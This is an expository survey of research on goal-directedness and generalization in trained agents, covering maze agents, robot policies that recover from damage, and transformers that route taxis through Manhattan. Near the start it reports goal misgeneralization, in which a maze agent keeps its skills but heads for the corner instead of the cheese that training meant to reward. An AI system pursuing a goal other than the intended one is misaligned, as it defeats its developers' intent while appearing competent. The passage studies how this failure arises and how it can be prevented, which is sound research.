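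The researchers then put the cheese in random places. The agent still found its way through mazes it had never seen, where an agent that had only memorized routes would have got lost. But it ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

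The generator varied the walls in every level but never the cheese's position relative to the corner. Going to the corner therefore earned full reward in all 100,000 mazes, and training gave the agent no reason to prefer the cheese. Procgen's creators meant its levels to vary enough that agents would have to learn general skills. The agent did learn a general skill, but varying the walls could not determine whether it would use that skill to reach the cheese or the corner.

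A blocked-path test would not have revealed the problem if the cheese had stayed in its usual place. The mouse would have kept reaching the cheese by different routes as the experimenter opened and closed corridors. This fits James's description of a fixed end reached by varying means, and an observer would naturally assume that the end was the cheese. Someone had to move the cheese to find out that the mouse was heading for the corner. A detour can at most show that an agent reaches some destination by varying means, and identifying that destination takes a separate test.

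Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within larger regions in the upper right. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and one to the corner, it reached the cheese 71 percent of the time. It was more likely to do so when the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese was short, even after the researchers controlled for path length.

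Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer of the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 percent of mazes. When the replacement came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place, that move changed in 11 percent. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent toward a place the researchers had picked, though they could not send it everywhere. The agent had apparently learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner, and which one it went for depended on the maze.

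Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure goal-directedness by testing whether a recorded path was more probable for an "agent" trying to reach some square or for a "device" reacting to its surroundings by fixed rules. They scripted paths on a 20 by 20 grid to imitate different kinds of failure. Paths to the real goal got a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and so did paths that led efficiently to the old goal after the goal had moved. Paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route got 0.07. By this measure, the misdirected mouse is as goal-directed as a mouse that finds the cheese. But the devices in the comparison responded only to the type of cell directly in front of them, so a high score doesn't rule out a larger table that stores an action for every square.

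### How much variation separates the cheese from the corner

Developers can prevent this mistake by making levels with the cheese away from the corner common enough in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a simple argument for why a few may not be enough. Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels have the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Training never finds a perfect policy, and if it accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, it can accept the corner-seeking agent whenever α is no larger than ε.

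In their own maze experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept going to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of levels. In a variant where the cheese usually sat on a dish, placing it off the dish in about 1 percent of levels was enough to stop agents from going for the dish. In CoinRun, the coin is normally at the far right of the level, and agents trained that way run to the end and often skip a coin placed earlier. Langosco and colleagues had seen a great improvement when the coin was elsewhere in 2 percent of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that CoinRun agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level also learned to collect coins anywhere. These differences suggest that no fixed percentage will work for every environment.

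Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by choosing training levels according to *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own. A corner-seeking agent has high regret when the cheese is somewhere else, so the method selects those levels more and more often. In the corner maze, it was enough for 1 percent of the original supply to be levels of this kind, and some versions needed fewer. If the supply contained none, the method had none to select, and it worked only when it could also edit levels in a way that moved the cheese.

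### What researchers hold out from very large worlds

Recent agents train on far more varied material than 10,000 mazes, and what a test can show about them depends on what the researchers kept out of training. For *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The goal in each is to make a green shape touch a blue one but not a red one. The researchers trained agents for 5 billion steps and tested them on 74 human-designed puzzles, including a pinball game and a walking robot. The agents solved most of the small puzzles and some of the medium ones at the first attempt, but made slow progress on the large ones.

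People made the test puzzles, and the agents did not train on them, so this is a stronger test than holding out a few seeds. Still, Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles lie "inside the support of the training distribution", meaning that the generator could have produced any of them. There are so many possible puzzles that the agents are very unlikely to have seen an exact copy in training, but they may well have seen similar mechanisms many times.

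*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) reports tests on several kinds of held-out material. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini model, plays video games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. It trained on three research environments and seven commercial games, mostly from recordings of people playing. In these games, the tests began from saved positions that were not in the training data. The maps, menus and items were the same as in training, so these positions were new starting points in familiar worlds, much like reachable states that an agent happened not to visit.

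The team also kept entire games out of the agent's gameplay training. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game, which they chose partly because it had been available only since June 2024 and so was new to Gemini as well. Another was Minecraft, in which they tested the agent on 50 tasks. The internet is full of writing about Minecraft, and the team wanted to see how far the agent could use Gemini's existing knowledge. An agent that gets around an obstacle in Minecraft may therefore be using a method Gemini had already learned, even if the agent never trained on Minecraft gameplay.

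The team also had the agent explore photorealistic worlds made on demand by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from text or images. The team points out that these scenes could not have been in the training data. But a new scene, like a new maze, can consist of familiar parts, such as streets, doors and stairs. The team judged the agent's performance in these worlds only by looking at examples and did not measure a success rate.

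Developers now also generate environments for language-model agents that use software tools. The *Rufus-Air* (2026) training recipe uses about 2,000 tasks, filtered from a collection of 10,000 in 1,000 synthetic environments. During training, the agent's score on held-out tasks from the same collection rose along with its training reward. This is evidence that the agent did not memorize individual tasks, but a habit suited to this collection would also raise both the score and the reward.

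*Agent-World* (2026) instead reports results on 23 benchmarks for agents trained in environments built from real databases and sets of tools. The agents improved on these benchmarks as their training environments became more diverse. A routine fitted to a generator is less likely to pass tests from outside it, as the Frogs agents' failure on human-made levels illustrates. But the benchmarks don't show what the underlying language model had read before this training began.

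## Domain randomization and recovery from damage

Robot developers also train on large numbers of generated variants, but they vary the robot and its physics instead of a map. A policy trained this way may keep working when someone ties a robot hand's fingers together or locks a robot dog's knee. How strongly this suggests that the policy has found a new way to reach its goal depends on how widely the simulated robots varied and whether any of them were close to the damaged one.

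### Varying the simulated robot

Real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break, so developers usually train their policies in simulation. No simulator matches the real machine exactly, and a policy can learn to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. *Domain randomization* reduces this problem by varying simulator parameters such as friction, mass, motor strength or lighting during training. The policy has to work across the whole range, and with luck the real robot falls within it.

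In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used a network to estimate the cube's orientation from camera images. Trained without domain randomization, the network was off by about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomization, the errors were about 7 and 8 degrees.

A list λ of d numbers describes each simulated environment, and the trainer draws λ from a distribution P. In the simplest version, a developer picks a fixed range for each number by hand. The policy has then been trained on any change that amounts to a value inside these ranges, such as a somewhat heavier load, even if nobody had that particular load in mind.

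As with the walls on the small grid, training covers single changes much better than combinations. If the trainer draws each parameter independently and uniformly, three particular parameters will all fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges about once in a thousand draws. For ten parameters, this will happen about once in ten billion draws.

### Widening the ranges automatically

It is hard to choose good ranges by hand. If they are too narrow, the policy fails on the real robot, and if they are too wide from the start, it may learn very slowly or not at all. Akkaya and colleagues therefore developed *automatic domain randomization* (ADR), which starts from a single environment calibrated on the real robot and widens the ranges as the policy improves. It draws each parameter λᵢ uniformly between a lower end and an upper end, and adjusts the ends as follows:

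1. Pick one parameter at random, and one end of its range.
2. Set that parameter exactly to that end, and draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches.
4. After 240 such results for the same end, take the average. If it is 20 or more, move the end outward by a small step. If it is 10 or less, move it inward.

The algorithm runs this test about half the time. Otherwise it draws every parameter from its range and uses the run only for training. To measure how broad the training has become, Akkaya and colleagues average the logarithm of the ranges' widths:

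H = (1/d) Σ log(upper endᵢ − lower endᵢ)

If every range doubles in width, H rises by log 2, or about 0.69.

The final ranges depend on what the policy could cope with, so an experimenter has to look them up in the training records. But ADR can only widen ranges for parameters that a developer has chosen to vary. It can make a finger's joints far stiffer than anyone expected, but it can't remove the finger unless a developer has made that an option.

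Developers now apply similar rules to whole bodies. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, trained one policy on variants of 50 legged robots, using up to 10 million different bodies per training run. Among other properties, they varied the size and mass of body parts, the directions of the joint axes, and each motor's torque and position limits. A single difficulty setting controls the range of every varied property, rising after successful episodes and falling after failures.

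### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI trained the policies for its five-fingered robot hand only in simulation. Training for the cube took the equivalent of roughly 13,000 years. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the policy only had to move the fingers to turn the top face or flip the cube over. The experiments therefore tested control, not puzzle-solving.

The researchers first compared policies on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to a series of up to 50 given orientations without dropping it. They ran ten trials with each policy on the real hand.

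| Training | Breadth H | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, 14 days | at most −0.348 | 2.7 |
| ADR after less than a day | −0.881 | 1.4 |
| ADR after 4 days | −0.135 | 3.2 |
| ADR after 14 days | 0.126 | 13.3 |
| ADR, long large-scale run | 0.305 | 16.0 |
| ADR, long large-scale run with the widest ranges | 0.393 | 32.0 |

Policies trained with broader randomization did better, but most of them had also trained for longer. In the fairest comparison, between the two policies that trained for 14 days with the same settings, ADR raised the average from 2.7 to 13.3. Results on the Rubik's cube followed the same pattern. Solving a fully scrambled cube took 43 turns and flips, and the best policy completed them all in two of ten trials.

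Akkaya and colleagues then interfered with the hand while it worked on the cube. They put a rubber glove on it, tied several fingers together with straps, and covered the hand and cube with a blanket. The policy still completed several turns and flips under each condition, although it had not trained on any of them. The researchers did not measure how much worse it did.

Some of these tests look less novel given the list of randomized parameters. A glove changes the hand's friction and surface shape, and training had varied the friction and the size of the hand's parts. The glove was new, but its physical effects may have been within the trained ranges. The straps are a better test because no parameter on the list ties one finger to another. But training did vary each joint's range of motion and the motors' force, so the policy may have trained with individually restricted fingers.

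### Breaking a joint in simulation

To test how the policy handled changes, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials, each requiring 50 cube flips. In trials without interference, the first flip was the slowest, and later flips took about 4 seconds on average, roughly 1.6 seconds less. The network's weights were fixed, so it could improve only through its memory, an internal state that it updates at every step.

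In one set of trials, the researchers erased this memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips. The next flip took longer, although nothing about the hand or the cube had changed, and then the policy sped up again. This is good evidence that the policy had been using information gathered during the trial. When the researchers instead kept the memory but drew new values for all the physical parameters, the policy also slowed down, and it dropped the cube more often than after a memory reset. It was probably still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.

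In a third set of trials, Akkaya and colleagues stopped a randomly chosen joint from moving. Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. The policy never did quite as well after this as in trials where a joint was broken from the start, and even in those trials it never matched its performance with an intact hand. They suggest that when a joint broke later, the policy's memory may have become too settled to adjust fully, or that it had less time to learn about the broken joint.

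The researchers also trained small networks to read physical facts from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, these networks were barely better than chance at predicting whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Within about ten seconds, they were right more than 80 percent of the time. They were much less accurate about the cube's mass, perhaps because mass matters less for this task.

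A broken joint is not on the list of randomized parameters, but several things on the list come close:

- Training shifted both ends of each joint's range of movement by random amounts. The amounts came from a normal distribution, which has no cutoff, so a joint could occasionally lose most of its travel.
- Training multiplied motor force by a random positive factor. A simulated motor could therefore become very weak, though never completely dead.
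- A second network with random weights interfered with the policy's commands.

The interfering network probably came closest to a broken joint. For each joint, the simulator carried out the mixture

(1 − α) × the policy's command + α × the random network's command

ADR controlled the size of α, which could differ from joint to joint. A joint with α close to 1 would hardly respond to the policy. Unlike a broken joint, it would still move, but the policy would have to rely mainly on the others. How often this happened depends on how far ADR had raised α. The broken-joint experiment is therefore convincing evidence that the policy adapted during the trial, but weaker evidence that it had no training in working around an unresponsive joint.

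### LocoFormer and the locked wheels

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) of the robotics company Skild AI varied the robot itself much more. They trained one walking policy on about 100,000 generated robots with two or four legs, with or without wheels. None was an exact copy of a robot on the market. The policy receives no description of the body it controls, so it has to work out what that body is like from what happens when it moves.

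LocoFormer also has a much longer memory than most walking policies, which use only the last few tenths of a second. Liu and colleagues describe one configuration that can use up to 18 seconds. The memory carries over when the robot falls and starts again. During training, the policy made practice attempts for a random length of time before a final attempt. Training maximized the total reward across all the attempts, which encouraged the policy to learn from its early falls.

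Liu and colleagues tested it in simulation on models of ten real robots that it had not trained on. On average, it covered 96 percent of the distance to its goal, or 98 percent after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot covered 99 percent.

They then changed the bodies of real robots, in some cases while the robots were moving. In one test, a four-legged robot with wheels on its feet was rolling when the team disabled the wheels. The policy soon switched to walking. When the team restored the wheels, it went back to rolling, which Skild AI describes as the more efficient behaviour. The robot kept moving by another means when its usual one failed, so it met James's criterion very well.

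But many of the robots in training had four legs and no wheels, so the policy had already learned to walk on four legs. A robot with locked wheels is much like a legged robot with unusually heavy feet. The team disabled the wheels by zeroing their *control gains*, which determine how strongly a motor responds to a command. Training had varied the simulated robots' control gains widely, so this change was not entirely new either. The policy still had to detect that the wheels had stopped responding, but the gait it switched to was close to a memorized detour.

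### Locked knees, stilts and cut legs

Other tests required movements that training was less likely to have taught. In one, Liu and colleagues locked a knee of a walking four-legged robot by replacing the policy's commands to that joint with a fixed position. The robot tipped forward at first, but the policy shifted the weight back onto the other three legs, and the robot could walk again after two to three seconds. To stay up, it had to keep its centre of mass inside the triangle formed by those three feet. The researchers call this an unseen scenario because their generator made no three-legged robots.

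In another test, they attached stilts that made the legs much longer relative to the body than any in training. The robot took a few unsteady steps before it walked stably. The team also cut off a robot's lower legs, which removed four joints and left it to walk on its knees. At first it only stepped in place, but then it began to swing its thighs much further and moved forward. This adaptation took seven to eight seconds according to the main text, but tens of seconds according to a figure caption.

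Sometimes the robot fell before the policy could adapt. When the team made a four-legged robot with no ankle motors stand on its hind legs, it fell on the first attempt. The policy kept its memory of the earlier falls, and on the third attempt the robot walked steadily and withstood pushes.

These are demonstrations on real hardware, and Liu and colleagues give no success rates. Still, the stilts and cut legs are better evidence of a new recovery than the wheels, because the resulting bodies were outside the range the generator produced.

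The locked knee is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues say they varied the standard physical parameters over a much wider range than earlier work did, but they don't give the ranges. They also say that joint limits varied a lot. A knee whose upper and lower limits almost coincide is practically locked, so the generator could have produced four-legged robots with one stiff knee even though it never produced a robot with three legs.

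The published description does not specify how narrow a joint's range could become or whether the limits varied separately for each leg. If all four knees always had the same limits, or if none ever lost more than half its travel, then balancing around a single locked knee was new to the policy. If one knee could become nearly rigid on its own, the policy may have been trained on something very similar. Liu and colleagues also say that training included heavy disturbances while the robots were moving, but they do not list them.

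Anyone with the training code could settle this by checking the smallest range it allowed for one knee while the others stayed normal. A stricter approach would exclude stiff and unresponsive joints from training altogether.

### A trained procedure for finding new movements

LocoFormer's recoveries may come from in-context adaptation rather than from stored movements or planning. If so, the movement that gets the damaged robot going may be new, but the policy learned during training how to find it.

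A policy with memory chooses each action from everything it has observed and done in the current episode, not only from the current state:

π(aₜ | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ)

Here t is the number of steps so far. If the policy has just sent a command to bend a knee and the knee has not moved, it can use that failure when choosing its next action, just as an agent with memory can use an earlier collision with a hidden wall.

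Suppose, as a simplified example, that a motor moves a joint by k times the commanded angle, and that k varies between 0.5 and 1.5 across the training robots. The policy has to move a joint 10 degrees. If it commands 10 degrees and the joint moves only 8, it could calculate that k is 0.8 and that it should command 12.5 next time. A policy that has learned this calculation can also handle a motor with k = 0.3, where the right command is about 33 degrees, because it has done the same calculation many times in training, even if it never needed so large a command.

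If a motor is completely dead (k = 0), however, no command moves the joint, and the robot has to compensate with its other joints. The calculation doesn't provide a way to do this. The robot needs to have learned one already, perhaps from training with motors too weak to be of much use, so it matters a lot whether training included nearly rigid or unresponsive joints.

Training can push a real network toward something with the same effect as this calculation, though the network is unlikely to carry out anything so neat. No single gait works for 100,000 different bodies, so a policy that adjusts its gait according to how its body responds to the first steps will earn more reward than one that moves the same way every time. Training therefore strengthens the weights that make this adjustment possible. Akkaya and colleagues expected this kind of learning to appear when there are too many environments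 for a network to memorize a separate solution for each.

The memory-reset experiment supports this explanation for the robot hand, since the policy slowed down as soon as it lost the information it had gathered. The evidence for LocoFormer is more indirect. Liu and colleagues doubled the ranges of the randomized parameters and found that robots stayed upright longer if the policy had more time to adapt first. The policy could therefore still adapt to some extent outside the ranges it was trained on. They also recorded the network's internal activity while it controlled four different humanoid robots. The activity was similar across the robots at first, but within five seconds it had separated into a distinct cluster for each one.

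A policy trained on the same robots with a different type of memory covered only 37 percent of the distance to its goals. Another policy received the dimensions of its body as input but had a memory of only 64 steps, and it covered 78 percent. A long memory therefore seems to have been useful even compared with a description of the robot, but the policies differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate memory.

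In-context adaptation could involve computation. A policy that tracks cube size or motor strength has part of what it needs to predict the results of its actions, P(s′|s,a), and it might use those predictions to choose between actions. It might equally have learned to respond directly to certain kinds of failure with certain corrections. A recovery that takes a few seconds is consistent with both explanations, and also with a stored gait, since the policy needs time to detect that something has changed. Some older robots were explicitly programmed to search a stored library of gaits after an injury by trying them out, but nobody programmed such a search into LocoFormer.

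### Policies trained for damage

Many robots recover from damage because their developers trained them to. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), a policy trains with motors that lose power and learns to infer from recent sensor readings which joint has failed. The training in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) encourages the policy to shift the robot's weight toward its healthy legs when one leg fails. Someone who saw only the resulting behavior might mistake it for spontaneous recovery like LocoFormer's with a locked knee.

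*FT-WBC* (2026) reviews work on four-legged robots and notes that researchers have gradually expanded training to cover more joints, more degrees of severity and more types of failure. It adds that preparing for a predefined set of faults does not fully address failures outside that set. To test how a robot handles those failures, researchers have to specify exactly which damage was in training, as some recent studies do.

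In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) built a four-legged robot from five modules, each with its own motor and battery. They trained separate expert policies for the intact robot and for robots that had lost one limb, both hind limbs or all four. They then trained a single policy to imitate the experts, using about 360 million recorded steps. This policy receives no information about which modules are missing.

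The researchers removed one hind limb, both hind limbs, or everything except one module from the real robot, and the policy kept it moving each time. They describe these cases as previously unseen, but training had included robots missing the same limbs. Only where the limb was cut was new, because the training robots had lost whole modules while the real one kept part of the severed module. Some training robots also had shortened limbs. The recoveries were therefore close to what the experts had already demonstrated.

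In simulation, they went further beyond the training data. They removed two diagonally opposite limbs or any three limbs, and in other runs they left all the limbs attached but cut the power to one or two motors. The robot usually moved faster with this policy than with its original walking policy, which had trained only on an intact body. Beating the original policy is a fairly low standard, but the result suggests that what this policy had learned from some injuries helped it with others.

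*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on robots with two, three and four legs, making the three-legged ones by deleting a leg from a four-legged model. Unlike LocoFormer, the policy receives a description of the robot's body, so it doesn't have to discover the body's shape by moving.

Oh and colleagues tested their policy on two real four-legged robots along a 50-metre outdoor route with slopes, steps and uneven ground. To make a robot three-legged, they locked all the joints of one leg but left it attached. The policy had been trained to walk on three legs, but without the weight of a locked fourth leg. It completed all 20 runs with three-legged configurations that had been in training, and 7 of 10 with one that had not. In the failed runs, the robot did not lift its feet high enough and caught them on branches or raised edges. The researchers conclude that the policy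 generalizes reliably only within the range of body shapes that training covered.

### When damage to one leg teaches the others

In *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer*, Guo and Gao (2025) separated training damage from test damage more clearly. They trained a policy on simulated four-legged robots that were either healthy or had the front right knee locked, then tested it with the knees of other legs locked instead. They also trained a policy for a six-legged robot with one of three specific motors disabled, then tested it with each of the other thigh and calf motors disabled in turn.

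The policy often walked well with damage it had not encountered before. When the calf motor of its left hind leg was dead, for instance, the six-legged robot covered 12.6 metres in 20 seconds with this policy, compared with 4.4 metres with a widely used method that estimates the robot's physical properties from its recent movements.

The network's design helps explain this. It processes every leg's readings with the same weights, so whatever it learns about a damaged leg is immediately available for the others. Guo and Gao also tested a variant in which each leg had its own learned label, which made it easier for the network to treat the legs differently. With the same hind calf motor disabled, this variant covered only 1.9 metres, although it did about as well as the original with some other motors disabled.

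Training had included a dead calf motor on the left middle leg, one position ahead of the hind leg. Losing the hind motor was still new damage, and the other legs had to support the body differently. But a network that processes all its legs in the same way had already trained on much of the problem.

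## Route-finding networks tested with detours and examined inside

With most of the damaged robots, researchers could only compare a recovery with a list of what training had varied. With some route-finding networks, researchers have searched the internal activity for a map, a plan or the goal's location, then altered what they found and observed the effect on the route.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

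In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give directions in Manhattan without showing them a map. They represented the borough as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They wrote each taxi ride as a short text containing the origin, the destination, a compass direction for each move (such as N or SW) and an end marker. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, learned to predict the next item in the text.

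The researchers made three sets of training rides and trained separate networks on each:

- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million rides, each by the shortest route between its two ends.
- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million rides. The researchers randomly altered the lengths of the streets, roughly as traffic would, and then took the shortest routes.
- *Random walks*: 91 million rides that wander through the streets.

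No test ride shared both its origin and its destination with a training ride. Without interference, the networks gave valid routes 96 to 99 percent of the time, and the shortest-path network found the shortest route in 97 percent of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move or, in the "adversarial" version, with the legal move the network had ranked lowest. They always left the taxi a way to reach its destination within 100 moves. The streets stayed the same, so the detours only pushed the taxi into off-policy states, as when someone moves an agent to another square. The table gives the percentage of rides that were still valid.

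| Training rides | Type of detour | No forced moves | 1% forced | 10% forced | 50% forced | 75% forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
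| Random walks | adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The shortest-path network's training rides averaged about 38 moves. If each move has a 1 percent chance of being forced, roughly 32 percent of rides that long (1 − 0.99³⁸) would have at least one forced move. The share of valid rides fell by 30 percentage points, so a single forced turn was apparently enough to make most of the affected rides invalid.

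The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference between the networks. Vafa and colleagues trained a much larger network on the noisy shortest paths, which contained about 14 times as much text as the plain ones, but it handled detours no better. Neither set of shortest paths included wrong turns, so neither network had an example of what to do after leaving the route.

A taxi forced into a side street may well have been in a state that some training ride had passed through. A state here is the current intersection and the destination, which are all that matter for the rest of the ride. There are about 21 million possible states, and the shortest-path rides contain roughly 110 million moves, or about five per state. But the network doesn't receive its current position. It has to work that out from the origin and the moves so far, and a sequence of moves with a wrong turn in it was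 unlike anything in training.

Random walks include many turns away from the destination but still end there. This set contains about 4.5 billion moves, an average of more than 200 for each state, though most were made much closer to the destination than those in the test rides. A test ride with an occasional forced turn therefore resembled the rides in the training data. The network's near-perfect scores at detour rates of 1 and 10 percent are what one would expect from coverage alone, so they are weak evidence that it computed new routes.

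Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained on synthetic games kept playing legally when the researchers forced moves on it, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### A map with impossible streets

Standard checks suggested that all three networks had learned the map. Nearly every move they ranked first was legal. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some fact from a network's internal activity, identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90 percent of the time.

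Vafa and colleagues thought these checks were too easy, because many intersections allow the same moves and a network can confuse two of them without making an illegal move. They devised a stricter test called *compression*. If two different routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both, so a network with a proper map should accept the same continuations for each. The random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1, the shortest-path network 0.10 and the noisy one 0.05.

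The researchers also tried to draw the map that the random-walk network seemed to be using. They had it produce 6,400 rides between random points and fitted streets to them, adding false streets only where a ride could not be drawn without them. The resulting map had streets running in directions that contradicted their labels, and flyovers above other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct rides at the same rate. The map from those rides looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks had not recovered the street map, and that their incoherent maps explained why they handled detours so badly.

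That conclusion is based on the networks' outputs, but a network with a perfect map could also give impossible directions if it lost track of its position.

### Inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same random-walk network's internal activity and came to a different view of the network. They averaged this activity over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each one, then identified the taxi's location by comparing new activity with these patterns. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they were right at least nine times out of ten.

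To test whether the network uses these patterns, the researchers edited its activity when the taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection and added the pattern for an intersection on a different side of the destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the network chose the move that would have been right from the false position. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it 8 percent of the time when the researchers used patterns from random intersections.

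The network also contained information about which streets lead where. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the pattern for an intersection, fed the network a move, and checked which pattern grew most. For 77 percent of streets, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most, out of more than 4,500 candidates. A probe trained on ordinary rides picked the correct next intersection 89 percent of the time, even from intersections left out of its training.

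The network keeps track of its position mostly by updating recent positions rather than adding up all its moves from the start. The researchers could identify the current intersection nearly 100 percent of the time on rides of about 30 moves, but only 15 percent of the time after they erased the record of past positions. Keeping the last six positions brought this back to 92 percent.

A separate part of the network's activity, which the researchers call the *goal compass*, represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. They could read this direction with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a direction they chose, the taxi travelled that way for the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99 percent of the taxi's moves were still legal, but the share of trips of 18 moves or more that reached the destination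 fell from 94 to 23 percent. Following the streets and heading for a destination were therefore largely separate abilities in this network.

An onlooker could easily have missed the compass, because the network's routes averaged 3.7 times the shortest possible length. The network had learned to wander from the random walks. Beckmann and colleagues found a direction in its activity that controlled the wandering, and adjusting it cut the routes to about 1.3 times the shortest length. The network still ended 89 percent of rides at the destination, down from 95 percent.

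### Why the random-walk network got lost

The network has to fit thousands of intersection patterns into a small part of its activity, so the patterns overlap. The correct pattern is usually strong enough to stand out. When it is weak, the pattern for another intersection can override it, and the network may output a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location.

Most of these mix-ups are harmless. The network tends to give similar patterns to intersections with the same legal moves, so the next move is often legal anyway, and the network can then use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake. Serious failures were concentrated in states where the ride had already taken at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. These made up 0.1 percent of states in rides like the training rides. In rides like those Vafa and colleagues used to draw their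 map, they made up 5.4 percent of states but led to 57 percent of the illegal moves.

Beckmann and colleagues repeated the hardest detour condition, in which the network's least favoured legal move replaces its choice 75 percent of the time. Across 10,000 rides, the network stopped at the destination in 64 percent, made an illegal move in 26 percent and stopped in the wrong place in 11 percent. Forced moves did not weaken the position signal more than moves the network chose. But the least favoured move nearly always led away from the destination, and after 60 moves the taxi was typically about 30 moves from it. States at least 40 moves into the ride and at least 20 from the end made up 32 percent of all states in these rides, compared with 0.4 percent in rides like those in training.

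If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's pattern after every move, and successful detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. In the map-drawing test, rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. The researchers had to supply the positions, but the network could still use its map and compass once it had them. But the repair fixed only about a quarter of the failed detours, so either it was too crude to restore the signal fully or something else was also going wrong.

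They also dispute what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network had correctly located the taxi at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and only moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The test apparently measured how hard the rest of the ride was more than whether the network identified the two routes as leading to the same place.

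This defence applies to the random-walk network. Beckmann and colleagues took some of the same measurements on the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths and found much poorer maps, in which they could reliably identify only 13 and 17 percent of intersections. Vafa and colleagues' verdict on those two networks therefore still looks reasonable. Yet both networks had a goal compass that could steer the taxi, with median errors of 26 and 23 degrees, even though they completed almost none of the hardest detours. The researchers did not trace those failures step by step, so nobody knows whether they have the same cause as the random-walk network's.

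Failure on the blocked-path test can therefore be as ambiguous as success, which broad coverage can produce even in an agent that has no map or goal. An agent that has both can still fail because of gaps in coverage. The random-walk network had a good map and a representation of its destination when it failed the severe detours, but an experimenter who saw only its illegal moves would have wrongly concluded that both were missing.

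The random-walk network's rerouting is hard to classify. The network uses a representation of its surroundings and its goal, as a computed detour requires. But the mechanisms that Beckmann and colleagues found act on one move at a time, by favouring legal moves and moves toward the destination. The researchers found no sign that the network plans a whole route in advance. The best evidence of such planning comes from a puzzle game.

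### Reading the plans of a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner or corridor can make the puzzle unsolvable. It therefore helps to work out a route for each box before pushing it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game's rules. Its network has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The network updates this memory three times before every move, and each update is called a *tick*.

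They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does either. Each probe saw only the 32 numbers in one layer of the network's memory for that square. These probes did far better than similar ones that saw the board itself, so the network must have already worked out much of this information.

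When the researchers drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once.

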